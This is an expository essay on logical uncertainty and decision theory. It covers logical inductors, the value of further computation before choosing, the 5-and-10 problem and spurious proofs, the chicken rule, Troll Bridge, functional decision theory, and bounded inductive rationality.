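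The traders are computer programs. On day *n* each trader produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and the time it takes to do so must not grow faster than some fixed power of *n*. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and use it as a rough definition of efficient computation. Suppose a trader buys $T_i(\phi)$ shares of a sentence $\phi$ on day $i$ at price $P_i(\phi)$, where a negative number means that it sells. In a world $W$, which marks each sentence true (1) or false (0), its net winnings by day $n$ are

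$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\phi} T_i(\phi)\,\bigl(W(\phi)-P_i(\phi)\bigr).$$

Garrabrant and colleagues calculate a trader's net winnings in every world that propositional logic can't yet rule out given the theorems listed so far. Many of these worlds are impossible, but the theorem prover has not yet reached their contradictions. A trader exploits the market if its losses are limited but its winnings are not, across all days and all the worlds not yet ruled out on each day. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. This definition considers only the best and worst cases, so it doesn't require counting or weighting the impossible worlds.

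Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the theorem prover lists the sentence, and gains 50 cents a day forever after that, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from claims that are never settled. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent 5 dollars. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every world not yet ruled out.

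The logical induction criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who has computed one digit of pi can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but he exploits it only if he has an efficient method that keeps winning without ever risking more than a fixed sum.

### How the prices are set

A price should depend on the traders' orders, but those orders depend on the price. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Suppose only two traders trade C. At price $p$ the first buys $3(0.92-p)$ shares and the second buys $0.84-p$. Their combined order is $3.6-4p$, which is zero at $p=0.9$. At that price the first buys 0.06 of a share and the second sells 0.06, so the reasoner running the market risks nothing on their trades.

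With many sentences, the algorithm looks for prices that stay the same when it adds to each one the number of shares the traders want to buy, counting sales as negative. If a result falls below 0 or above 1, the algorithm sets it to 0 or 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the orders vary continuously with the prices. At these prices, the combined order buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make money in any world. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which adds up to less than a dollar over all days.

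There are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, so the algorithm combines them into one firm. It admits the $k$th trader on day $k$, runs a copy of it with each whole-dollar budget $b$, and multiplies that copy's trades by $2^{-k-b}$. It also scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget. As a result, the firm can never lose more than 2 dollars. If some trader could exploit the market, its scaled-down winnings would grow without limit while the other traders' losses stayed within 2 dollars, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the prices keep the firm's winnings below a dollar, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

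A sentence like the one about Q shows why traders must be continuous. Let S say "the price of S today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, S is true and everyone should buy, and otherwise S is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would clear the market. With continuous traders, the price of late sentences of this kind settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

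### What the market learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of any one sentence must converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence low and selling it high.

The digits of pi show how this improves on counting cases. When we counted every true-or-false combination of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", each sentence had a probability of ½. In a market with those probabilities as prices, a trader could sell one share of each sentence at 50 cents, collect 5 dollars, and pay out only 1 dollar whichever digit turned up. If prices stayed this way for one distant digit after another, the trader would exploit the market. The ten prices must therefore come to add up to about 1 dollar, even for digits that nobody has computed.

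Suppose, too, that the price of "the digit is a 7" kept falling to 8 cents for distant digits. A trader could buy at that price, holding no more than one share's worth of unsettled claims at any time. If about one claim in ten turned out to be true, it would gain 2 cents a share on average, and its winnings would grow without limit. The price for late digits must therefore approach 10 cents, as must the prices for the other nine values. This assumes that no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved this about pi, though it seems very likely.

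The operator can use the same assumption to check her own 0.9. Suppose 180 of 200 conjectures resembling C turned out to be true, but only 35 of the 50 about prime numbers did. If C is about primes, she should start from 0.7, and at 0.7 she would choose Plan I. She should use the record of a whole group only if she has no quick way to divide it into parts with noticeably different records.

The market can also price a claim highly before it is proved. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though arithmetic cannot prove this in general. The claim for each input *n* can be proved by running the program, but this may take an extremely long time. The market still learns to price the *n*th claim near 1 dollar by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough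 of the earlier ones.

A reasoner's record is harder to judge when many claims depend on one fact. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each cluster repeats a single claim that some distant digit of pi is even. The right credence for an undecided cluster is ½. But after four clusters, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences belong to the last one, so either more than 90% or less than 10% of them have turned out to be true. A reasoner who said ½ every time looks badly wrong, though she made no mistake. Plan L has the same structure, because "the program works at this station" is one claim repeated 100 times. If all 100 stations fail, that counts as one miss for her credence of 0.9, rather than 100 misses.

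### Deadlines

The operator has to choose on a particular day, and the criterion guarantees nothing about prices on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to 0, because traders can make only a limited profit from one bad day. If the operator's deadline is day 23, the theory doesn't rule out a price of 0 for C.

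She can't avoid this by waiting until the prices are reliable, because no program can calculate how long that takes in every case. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of 1 dollar. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking for a day on which its price fell below the program's bound for theorems. One of these searches would eventually succeed, since the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 dollar. But no program can decide in general which sentences of arithmetic are provable.

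The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot focus its computation on C or allow for Savage's cost of thinking. Using its prices to choose actions raises further problems. It is better to treat the criterion as an account of what good credences are like in the long run than as a way to calculate one by a deadline.

Two logical inductors can also disagree about C on any given day. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) finds similar room for disagreement in a model of fair bets on unproved statements that draws on probability and the theory of algorithms. MacFie relates the model to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a result with high probability where certainty is too expensive. According to MacFie, such probabilities would be partly subjective.

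### Estimates published in 2026

A more practical way mathematicians form such judgments is to replace a difficult function with a random one and see what would then be true. Harald Cramér did this for the prime numbers in 1936. *Repellent properties of perfect powers on partition functions* (2026) applies the method to the number of ways of writing a whole number as a sum of smaller ones. It models such functions with a random variable and works out which statements would hold with probability 1. It supports the model with computations in which the fractional parts of the roots of these counts appear to be evenly spread.

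Suppose C is the claim that no whole number is an exception to some rule. The operator has checked the first million numbers and found no exceptions, and she uses a random model in which each number *n* has a 1/*n*² chance of being one. Under this model, the expected number of exceptions beyond the first million is about one millionth, so almost all of her remaining doubt is about whether the model fits. If she is 80% confident that it does, and would give C a credence of 0.5 if it didn't, her credence in C is about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Checking another million numbers would barely change this, but evidence about whether the model fits could change it a lot.

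Such models usually go wrong by treating connected events as independent. The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that 4 divided by any whole number above 1 is a sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. *A Ceiling Continued Fraction Approach to the Erdős-Straus Conjecture* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that there are only finitely many counterexamples. It considers a sequence of attempts to find such a sum for each prime and estimates how often all of them would fail. The estimate is the weak step, because the later attempts might also be likely to fail for the primes where the early ones fail. The paper calculates that one obvious source of dependence, shared prime factors, doesn't make pairs of failures more likely to occur together, but acknowledges that this leaves open how a whole run of failures affects the next attempt. That effect could be large. If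 each of ten attempts fails half the time, all ten fail in 1 of 1,024 cases when they are independent, but in half of all cases when one shared fact decides them.

Computed evidence can also be much weaker than it looks. *Certified computations on no-three-in-line problems* (2026) concerns the number of ways to place points on a square grid with no three in a line. An earlier version reported overwhelming evidence, at thirteen standard deviations, that a heuristic formula has the right rate of growth, a claim since withdrawn. The method builds arrangements at random and counts how many reach the required size. The two estimates behind the claim rested on 160 and 5 successes, each out of 200,000 attempts, and repeating the second calculation gave an answer more than five times as large. The method had been accurate to within about 2% in small cases with known answers, so the operator should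 ask how many successes an estimate rests on as well as whether the method is sound.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center measured how accuracy improves with computation when estimating one kind of mathematical quantity, the average output of a simple neural network with randomly chosen weights over random inputs. The weights determine this average, so someone who has the weights but not the average is logically uncertain about it. The usual way to estimate the average is to run the network on many sample inputs. Wu and colleagues instead start with a summary of how the inputs are distributed (their means, their covariances and, for greater accuracy, measures of how far they depart from a bell curve) and calculate how each layer of the network changes that summary.

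They prove that, when one needs high accuracy, their method takes less time than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it had smaller errors than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events, for which sampling yields few successes or none. These results are much closer to what the operator needs than a guarantee about the distant future. However, the proofs concern average error over networks with random weights and assume a restricted class of networks. C is a single claim that nobody drew at random from a known collection, so she can't simply apply the same error rates to it.

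### When to stop computing

The operator already knows that settling C before choosing is worth nine stations at a credence of 0.9. At a credence of *c* it is worth

$$V(c)=100c+90(1-c)-\max(100c,\ 90)$$

stations, before she subtracts the cost of doing so. The last term is the value of the plan she would choose without an answer. At 0.99 settling C is worth only 0.9, because she would install Plan L anyway and would almost certainly be right. At 0.6 it is 6. She is less sure about C at 0.6 than at 0.9, but the answer is worth less to her, because she already has a good alternative in Plan I and a proof would gain her only ten stations.

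Suppose a proof search is certain to settle C, but the delay and computer time it takes would be as bad as losing five stations. If her credence in C is 0.9, she should run the search, which leaves her four stations ahead on average. At 0.6 she should also search, for an average gain of one station. At 0.99 searching would lose her about four stations on average, so she should install Plan L at once.

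Real searches can fail, so it matters what she searches for. The table compares a search for a proof, which succeeds half the time if C is true, with a search for an exception, which succeeds half the time if C is false. Neither succeeds otherwise. The value of each search is given in stations, before subtracting the resources it uses.

| Credence in C | Plan chosen without searching | Settling C for certain | Search for a proof | Search for an exception |
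|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | I | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | either | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | L | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

At a credence of 0.99, searching for a proof is worthless, because she installs Plan L even if the search fails and her credence drops to about 0.98. At 0.6, searching for an exception is also worthless, because she stays with Plan I even if the search fails and her credence rises to 0.75. She should look for whatever could change her mind, which is a proof when she favours Plan I and an exception when she favours Plan L.

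These figures assume that she doesn't expect a search to move her credence up or down on average. At 0.9, the search for an exception has a 5% chance of taking her to 0 and a 95% chance of taking her to about 0.947, so the average is still 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long-run version of this for logical inductors, whose prices come to match their own expected later prices. If the operator expects a day's thought to raise her credence in C, she should raise it now.

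A step that looks worthless on its own can be worth taking if it shows whether to take the next one. Suppose her credence is 0.6, and a day's work would lose her one station but move her credence to 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability. Neither result would make her abandon Plan I, so the day seems wasted. But a second day, which would lose her five more stations, would settle C. At 0.8 the second day is worth eight stations and she should go on, while at 0.4 it is worth four and she should stop. Half the time she gains three stations from continuing, so the first day is worth 1.5 stations, more than the one she loses by it. If she committed to both days at the start, she would only break even.

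This calculation also takes time, but the operator can avoid most of it because she doesn't need a precise credence to decide whether to search. If settling C means giving up five stations, she should do it at any credence between 0.5 and about 0.94. V(*c*) is never more than 9 at any credence, so if every way of settling C means giving up at least ten stations, she can rule out searching before she forms any view about C.

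## Saying what each action would lead to when the choice is itself a logical fact

The operator can put a value on Plan L because C is unrelated to how she decides. The problem is harder when the unsettled fact is the choice itself. If a computer program picks the plan, its choice follows logically from its code and inputs, just as a digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. If the program picks Plan I, then asking what would have happened if it had picked Plan L means supposing something logically impossible.

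Yet the program can't compare its options without some view of what each would lead to, including the one it won't take. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls a logically impossible supposition of this sort a counterpossible. Some logical counterfactuals, or statements about what would follow from such a supposition, seem sensible. For example, much of the Internet's encryption would fail if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, and that would still seem right after somebody proved the supposition false. But in ordinary logic a false supposition implies everything, so it would also imply that the encryption is safe. A theory of choice therefore needs another way to tell which logical counterfactuals are sensible.

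### Conditioning on the action

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, and the usual formula for that probability is

$$P(O \text{ given } A)=\frac{P(O \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}.$$

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. If it knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the 5, then its probability of taking the 10 is 0, and the formula requires dividing 0 by 0. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a logically omniscient agent that knows its own code always has this problem. A more limited agent has it whenever it succeeds in predicting its own action.

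If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the formula can be used, but it can still recommend the wrong action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse option and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Suppose our agent gives such damage a probability of one in a million and expects it to mean a repair bill of 50 dollars. If it takes the 10, it must be damaged, so taking the 10 has an expected value of 10 − 50 = −40 dollars. It therefore takes the 5, and because an undamaged agent reasons this way, only a damaged one would take the 10. The conditional probabilities are correct, but they reflect what might make the agent take the 10, and the agent needs to know what taking the 10 would cause.

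An opponent can exploit an agent that reasons this way. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and uses the program's code to predict whether it would pay her $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message, which explains all of this, if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. Under EDT, the program pays after reading the message, because it concludes that paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is one and a loss of $150 million.

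Paying can't prevent a scandal. A program that pays will receive the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars. A program that refuses has an expected loss of 0.6 million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein think that the usual defence of EDT in the smoking case fails here, because the program has no craving or other inner symptom that would be evidence of a scandal.

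Conditioning is still attractive because it requires no theory of what depends on what, and because the agent can check its prediction against the result whenever it takes an action.

### The 5 and the 10

An agent might instead try to prove what each action leads to. Suppose it reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also be used to prove facts about programs. In a version of the problem that Demski and Garrabrant present, the world is a short program that pays the agent the amount it chooses. The agent's program looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves such a statement with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. If it finds no such proof in the time allowed, it takes the 10.

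If the search is long enough, this agent takes the 5, although one would expect it to take the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". In arithmetic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the second half of P is true of any agent that doesn't take the 10.

1. Suppose arithmetic proves P.
2. The agent then finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
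3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore P is true.

The argument shows only that P is true if it is provable. But the agent can carry out the same argument in arithmetic, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 does the rest. Writing □P for "P is provable", Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if arithmetic proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then arithmetic proves } P.$$

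Arithmetic therefore does prove P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves. This is surprising, because one might expect arithmetic to prove it for every P. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The proof of L can be checked in arithmetic, so arithmetic also proves that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. We are assuming that if P is provable it is true, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. So L is provable, and therefore so is P.

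Everything the agent proves is true, and further thought would not change its choice. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, because the agent rejects the 10 based on a statement that is true only because it rejects the 10. People can have equally absurd ideas about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is sure to take the 10 might think she would have to be blind to take the 5, but this does her no harm because her absurd idea is about the worse option.

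A spurious proof can also mislead an agent whose program looks less rigged than this one, which takes the 5 if it finds any proof in which the 5 does better and takes the 10 only by default. Suppose the agent instead stops at the first proof it finds of what both actions lead to, and picks the better action. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the 10, because it takes only a few steps to prove that the world pays out whatever the agent takes. But if a more complicated program with the same behaviour replaces the world, that proof gets longer and the spurious one barely changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Making the agent only 95% sure that it faces this choice doesn't help much, because the same spurious proof can still work for the case where it does.

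A blunter remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action and, if it finds one, immediately takes that action. Suppose again that arithmetic proves P. The world's code shows that taking the 10 pays 10, but P implies that it pays 0, so together they prove that the agent won't take the 10. Under the chicken rule, the agent then takes the 10 and gets 10 dollars, which makes P false. The argument for P therefore fails at its second step, and Löb's theorem no longer applies. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent never acts on the rule, because no such proof exists.

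Soares and Fallenstein describe a method that gets this protection without a separate rule. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action for which it can prove "if I do this, I get that outcome". If arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since a false supposition implies everything. The agent would then take either that action or another that it had also proved leads to the best outcome. Taking the ruled-out action would contradict the proof, so the agent would have to take the other one, and spurious proofs can't lead it to a worse choice.

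The protection works only when an agent is choosing for itself. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the method to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that this program does not output Medium, and so proves that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. If the method checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

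Even genuine proofs can lead such an agent to a bad result. Suppose a person and a proof-searching agent that can predict her perfectly each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each wins the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9, and its best reply is 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor wins less.

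The main advantage of proof search is that nobody has to tell the agent where it, or any copy of it, appears in the world, because any proof about the outcome must account for this. But the method works only if the agent can find proofs, and the operator has to act without one.

### Conditional bets in a market

A logical inductor, the market whose prices serve as credences, can give an agent expectations about facts the agent can't prove. The agent could compare the market's expected payoffs conditional on taking the 5 and on taking the 10, and choose the action with the higher one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this method can fail as badly as proof search.

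A conditional bet is void if its condition turns out false, and everyone gets their money back. Suppose the agent faces the same two bills every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. This trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10. Nobody else has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the 5. The first bet was accurate and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make both bets again the next day. A market normally corrects a bad opinion by making its holder poorer, but it can't test the second bet because the agent never takes the 10.

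One reply to Garrabrant's post points out that a market that was certain of everything already proved would get this example right, because the agent can easily prove that taking the 10 yields 10. But the example stands in for cases where no such proof is available. Another suggestion was to subsidise traders so that the market always gives each action some minimum probability. That doesn't work either, because the bet is void unless the agent takes the 10, whatever probability the market gave that action.

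So the agent has to take the 10 sometimes. Under forced exploration, it takes each action with some small probability ε (epsilon), regardless of what it expects to happen. The rich trader then loses money each time the agent explores by taking the 10, and the agent eventually learns to take the 10 on nearly all the other days too. The drawback is that some actions are disastrous even once, and an agent that tries everything will eventually take those too, such as pressing a button that destroys the world.

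Garrabrant's more serious objection is that an action may have different results when the agent takes it by chance than when the agent chooses it. Suppose the agent receives $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5 bill, plus whichever bill it takes. It explores by taking each bill 1% of the time.

| The agent's habit | Bonus | Total from the 5 | Total from the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
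| Take the 5 | 99 | 104 | 109 |
| Take the 10 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Whichever habit the agent has, it learns from exploring that taking the 10 pays 5 dollars more. It therefore settles into taking the 10 and gets 11 dollars a day, although an agent with the other habit gets 104. The market can't predict which days are for exploring, so the agent never learns from exploring how a change of habit would affect the bonus. This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor knows no more than the agent does.

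Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example, in which a person applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant explores by stealing something on one random occasion, the interviewer may not have foreseen it, so theft looks profitable. But she won't get the job if theft is her settled policy, because the interviewer will recognize that.

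### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and forced exploration both make an agent take actions for reasons unrelated to their merits. *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which a troll punishes this. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but the troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the axioms of arithmetic that the agent reasons from are inconsistent.

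| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for proofs of how much utility each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove.

1. Suppose I cross.
2. Suppose also that I can prove "if I cross, I get −10".
3. I can prove that staying pays 0, so I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
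4. Since I do cross, arithmetic proves that I do, because anyone can run my program and see. It therefore proves that I get −10 and also that I get 0 or 10, so it is inconsistent.
5. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.

So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and it doesn't cross.

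Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs. Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. But although the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, it stays because it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent.

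An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross, even if it is 99% confident that arithmetic is consistent, which should make crossing worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. *Troll Bridge* considers an EDT agent that gives probability 0 to anything arithmetic refutes and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses. Crossing can't have looked better than staying, so the chicken rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then applies as before, and the agent stays.

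The argument hardly depends on the payoffs. If the agent lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, crossing would be worthwhile so long as the agent gave the safe outcome a probability of more than about one in ten million, yet it would still refuse. Experience with the bridge doesn't prevent this either. An agent that uses a logical inductor and explores at random might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 units each time, until it finds the proof and never chooses to cross again.

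One reader suggested that the agent's reasoning is sane. To cross, it would have to prove that crossing was a good idea. That would mean proving that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. A reply compares this to a chess player who thinks, "I would have to be mad to make that move, so the rest of my moves would be terrible." She can't tell that the move is mad until she has worked out what it leads to without assuming that she is mad. Otherwise she may avoid a good move only because she is someone who avoids it. This objection to the method seems right to me, though it doesn't supply a better one.

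Agents that do not reason logically can avoid this problem. A program that learns only from rewards, and starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, will cross, collect its 10 units and keep crossing. *Troll Bridge* leaves agents that do reason logically with a dilemma, because they need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs of the kind that made an agent take the 5, but the rule exposes them to the troll. An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, used a more abstract form of the same problem against Garrabrant's proposal to judge logical counterfactuals by proof length.

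### Changing the output wherever the procedure runs

When an FDT agent imagines a different output of its decision procedure, it holds fixed everything that does not depend on that output. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, knows that the other is identical, and cares only about its own payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
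|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent holds its twin's action fixed, because neither twin can affect the other. If it thinks the twin will cooperate with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever *p* is. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An FDT agent reasons that one procedure produces both actions, so each twin gets 2 if the procedure outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect". It therefore cooperates. CDT's calculation relies on the two cases in which the twins act differently, although these never occur.

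*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls the relation between the procedure and everything that varies with its output subjunctive dependence. Causal dependence is a special case, but statistical correlation alone is not enough. This is why FDT and EDT differ in the case of the researcher and the scandal. The researcher's prediction depends on the output of the trading program's procedure, but the scandal doesn't, so an FDT agent holds the scandal fixed and refuses to pay.

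The theory can also handle imperfect copies if someone supplies the right diagram. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the diagram, arrows run from the agent's procedure and from a random event to the opponent's action. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. It should defect if the opponent matches it less than 75% of the time.

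Both examples specify where the arrows go. An agent that starts from a detailed description of the physical world has to find them itself, and Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles. One is that the description might list transistors or molecules, and the agent would have to recognise that two arrangements of them run the same algorithm, even if somebody had written one version in another programming language or deliberately disguised it.

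The other obstacle is working out how a change in one procedure's output affects other procedures. The output of a procedure like "do what the agent does 80% of the time" clearly depends on the agent's output. But an opponent might never refer to the agent, and instead use a rough model of how such agents behave, or a different method that usually gives the same answer. Saying what that opponent would do requires knowing which laws of logic would fail if a program output something it doesn't actually output, and how far the failure would spread. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that the question has an answer. Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals as a major open problem in 2019.

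*Functional Decision Theory* discusses a variant that tries to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent considers what would happen if she used each decision function in a list that excludes her own, then copies the one that does best. This seems to move the difficulty elsewhere, because in the twin case she still has to decide whether her twin would also use the new function. If the twin would keep the old one, the new function does better by defecting. If the twin would switch too, she has already assumed the link that the diagram was supposed to justify.

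FDT therefore gives attractive answers when somebody outside the problem has drawn the diagram. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is why the right answers look easy to us. We describe a decision problem as a world with a gap in it and consider what happens when different agents fill it, but the agent itself never sees that gap.

### Counterfactuals without a correct answer

There may be no correct diagram to find. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, compares the search for one to trying to work out the laws of probability by first deciding what everybody ought to believe. Those laws leave most beliefs open and only require a person's credences to be consistent with one another. Demski proposes treating counterfactuals the same way, as opinions an agent may hold so long as they meet a few conditions.

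The most permissive version mainly requires that if an agent believes doing B would lead to A, and it does B, then A happens. The agent can therefore test a belief about an action by taking that action. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration. It always takes the action that looks best, counting what it could learn, so it may try something that looks slightly worse today. Unlike an agent that explores at random, it can avoid pressing the button that destroys the world.

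This agent can cross the troll's bridge. The argument against crossing relies on the assumption that an agent with a proof that crossing yields −10 would not cross. If the agent's counterfactual opinions need not follow its proofs, it might have such a proof and still expect 10 from crossing. The assumption then fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and no such proof appears.

Demski nevertheless rejects the permissive version, which lets an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski argues that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. This supports using the same expectations as EDT. But if an agent calculates its counterfactuals from its conditional probabilities, the troll argument leads it not to cross the bridge. Demski proposes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in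 every real situation without one being defined by the other. On the bridge, both would be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Inside the troll argument, where the agent supposes that it has proved crossing to be bad, the conditional expectation falls but the counterfactual one need not.

One objection is that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would be punishing everyone who doesn't decide by EDT. Since EDT agents don't cross anyway, nobody could cross safely, and refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

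It is much less clear how an agent would learn to make the two agree. Suppose the small box in a version of Newcomb's problem holds $1, the big box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. The agent starts by believing that taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only the big one. One day it takes only the big box and finds $10. It concludes that it would have had $11 if it had taken both. A trader who bet that it would have had $1 is right, but will probably never collect, because the agent can't go back and take both boxes that day.

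If the bets were void when their conditions were false, the trader who believed in the 11 would no longer profit from an uncheckable claim, and accurate traders might eventually win. But ordinary conditional bets respond to proofs in the way the troll exploits. Demski wants bets that are void in the same way but don't respond to such proofs, and admits to not having constructed them. The proposal shows where the troll's argument could fail, but an agent can't yet use it.

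### Promises in place of counterfactuals

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no counterfactuals. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick.

Oesterheld and colleagues motivate their approach with an offer that no logically omniscient agent can handle. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, faced with this choice, would pick the first option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what it will pick, so it knows the other option is better. If it picks the first, it gets ½ but the second would have paid 1, and if it picks the second, it gets 0 but the first would have paid ½. No agent can always pick the better option here, and one that judges itself by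 what it could have had will regret either choice. Oesterheld and colleagues think the agent should learn to take the ½.

With each choice, the agent publishes an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get, and $r_t$ is the reward it does get. The first half of their criterion is that it must not overestimate in the long run:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

On its own this is easy to satisfy, since an agent could estimate 0 every time. The second half concerns hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward $h_t$ for taking it. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate only finitely often, the agent need not do anything about it. If it does so infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendation on an infinite set of rounds $M$, and the hypothesis's record on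 those tests,

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

must fall without limit over the rounds $T$ on which the agent rejects it. In other words, the agent may keep turning down a generous promise only if the hypothesis keeps breaking its promises.

Suppose the agent keeps taking the 5, for a reward of 0.5, when it could take the 10 for a reward of 1. One hypothesis recommends the 10 every time and promises a reward of 1. That is more than the agent's estimate, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. Every test yields exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also receive 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the 10 almost every time.

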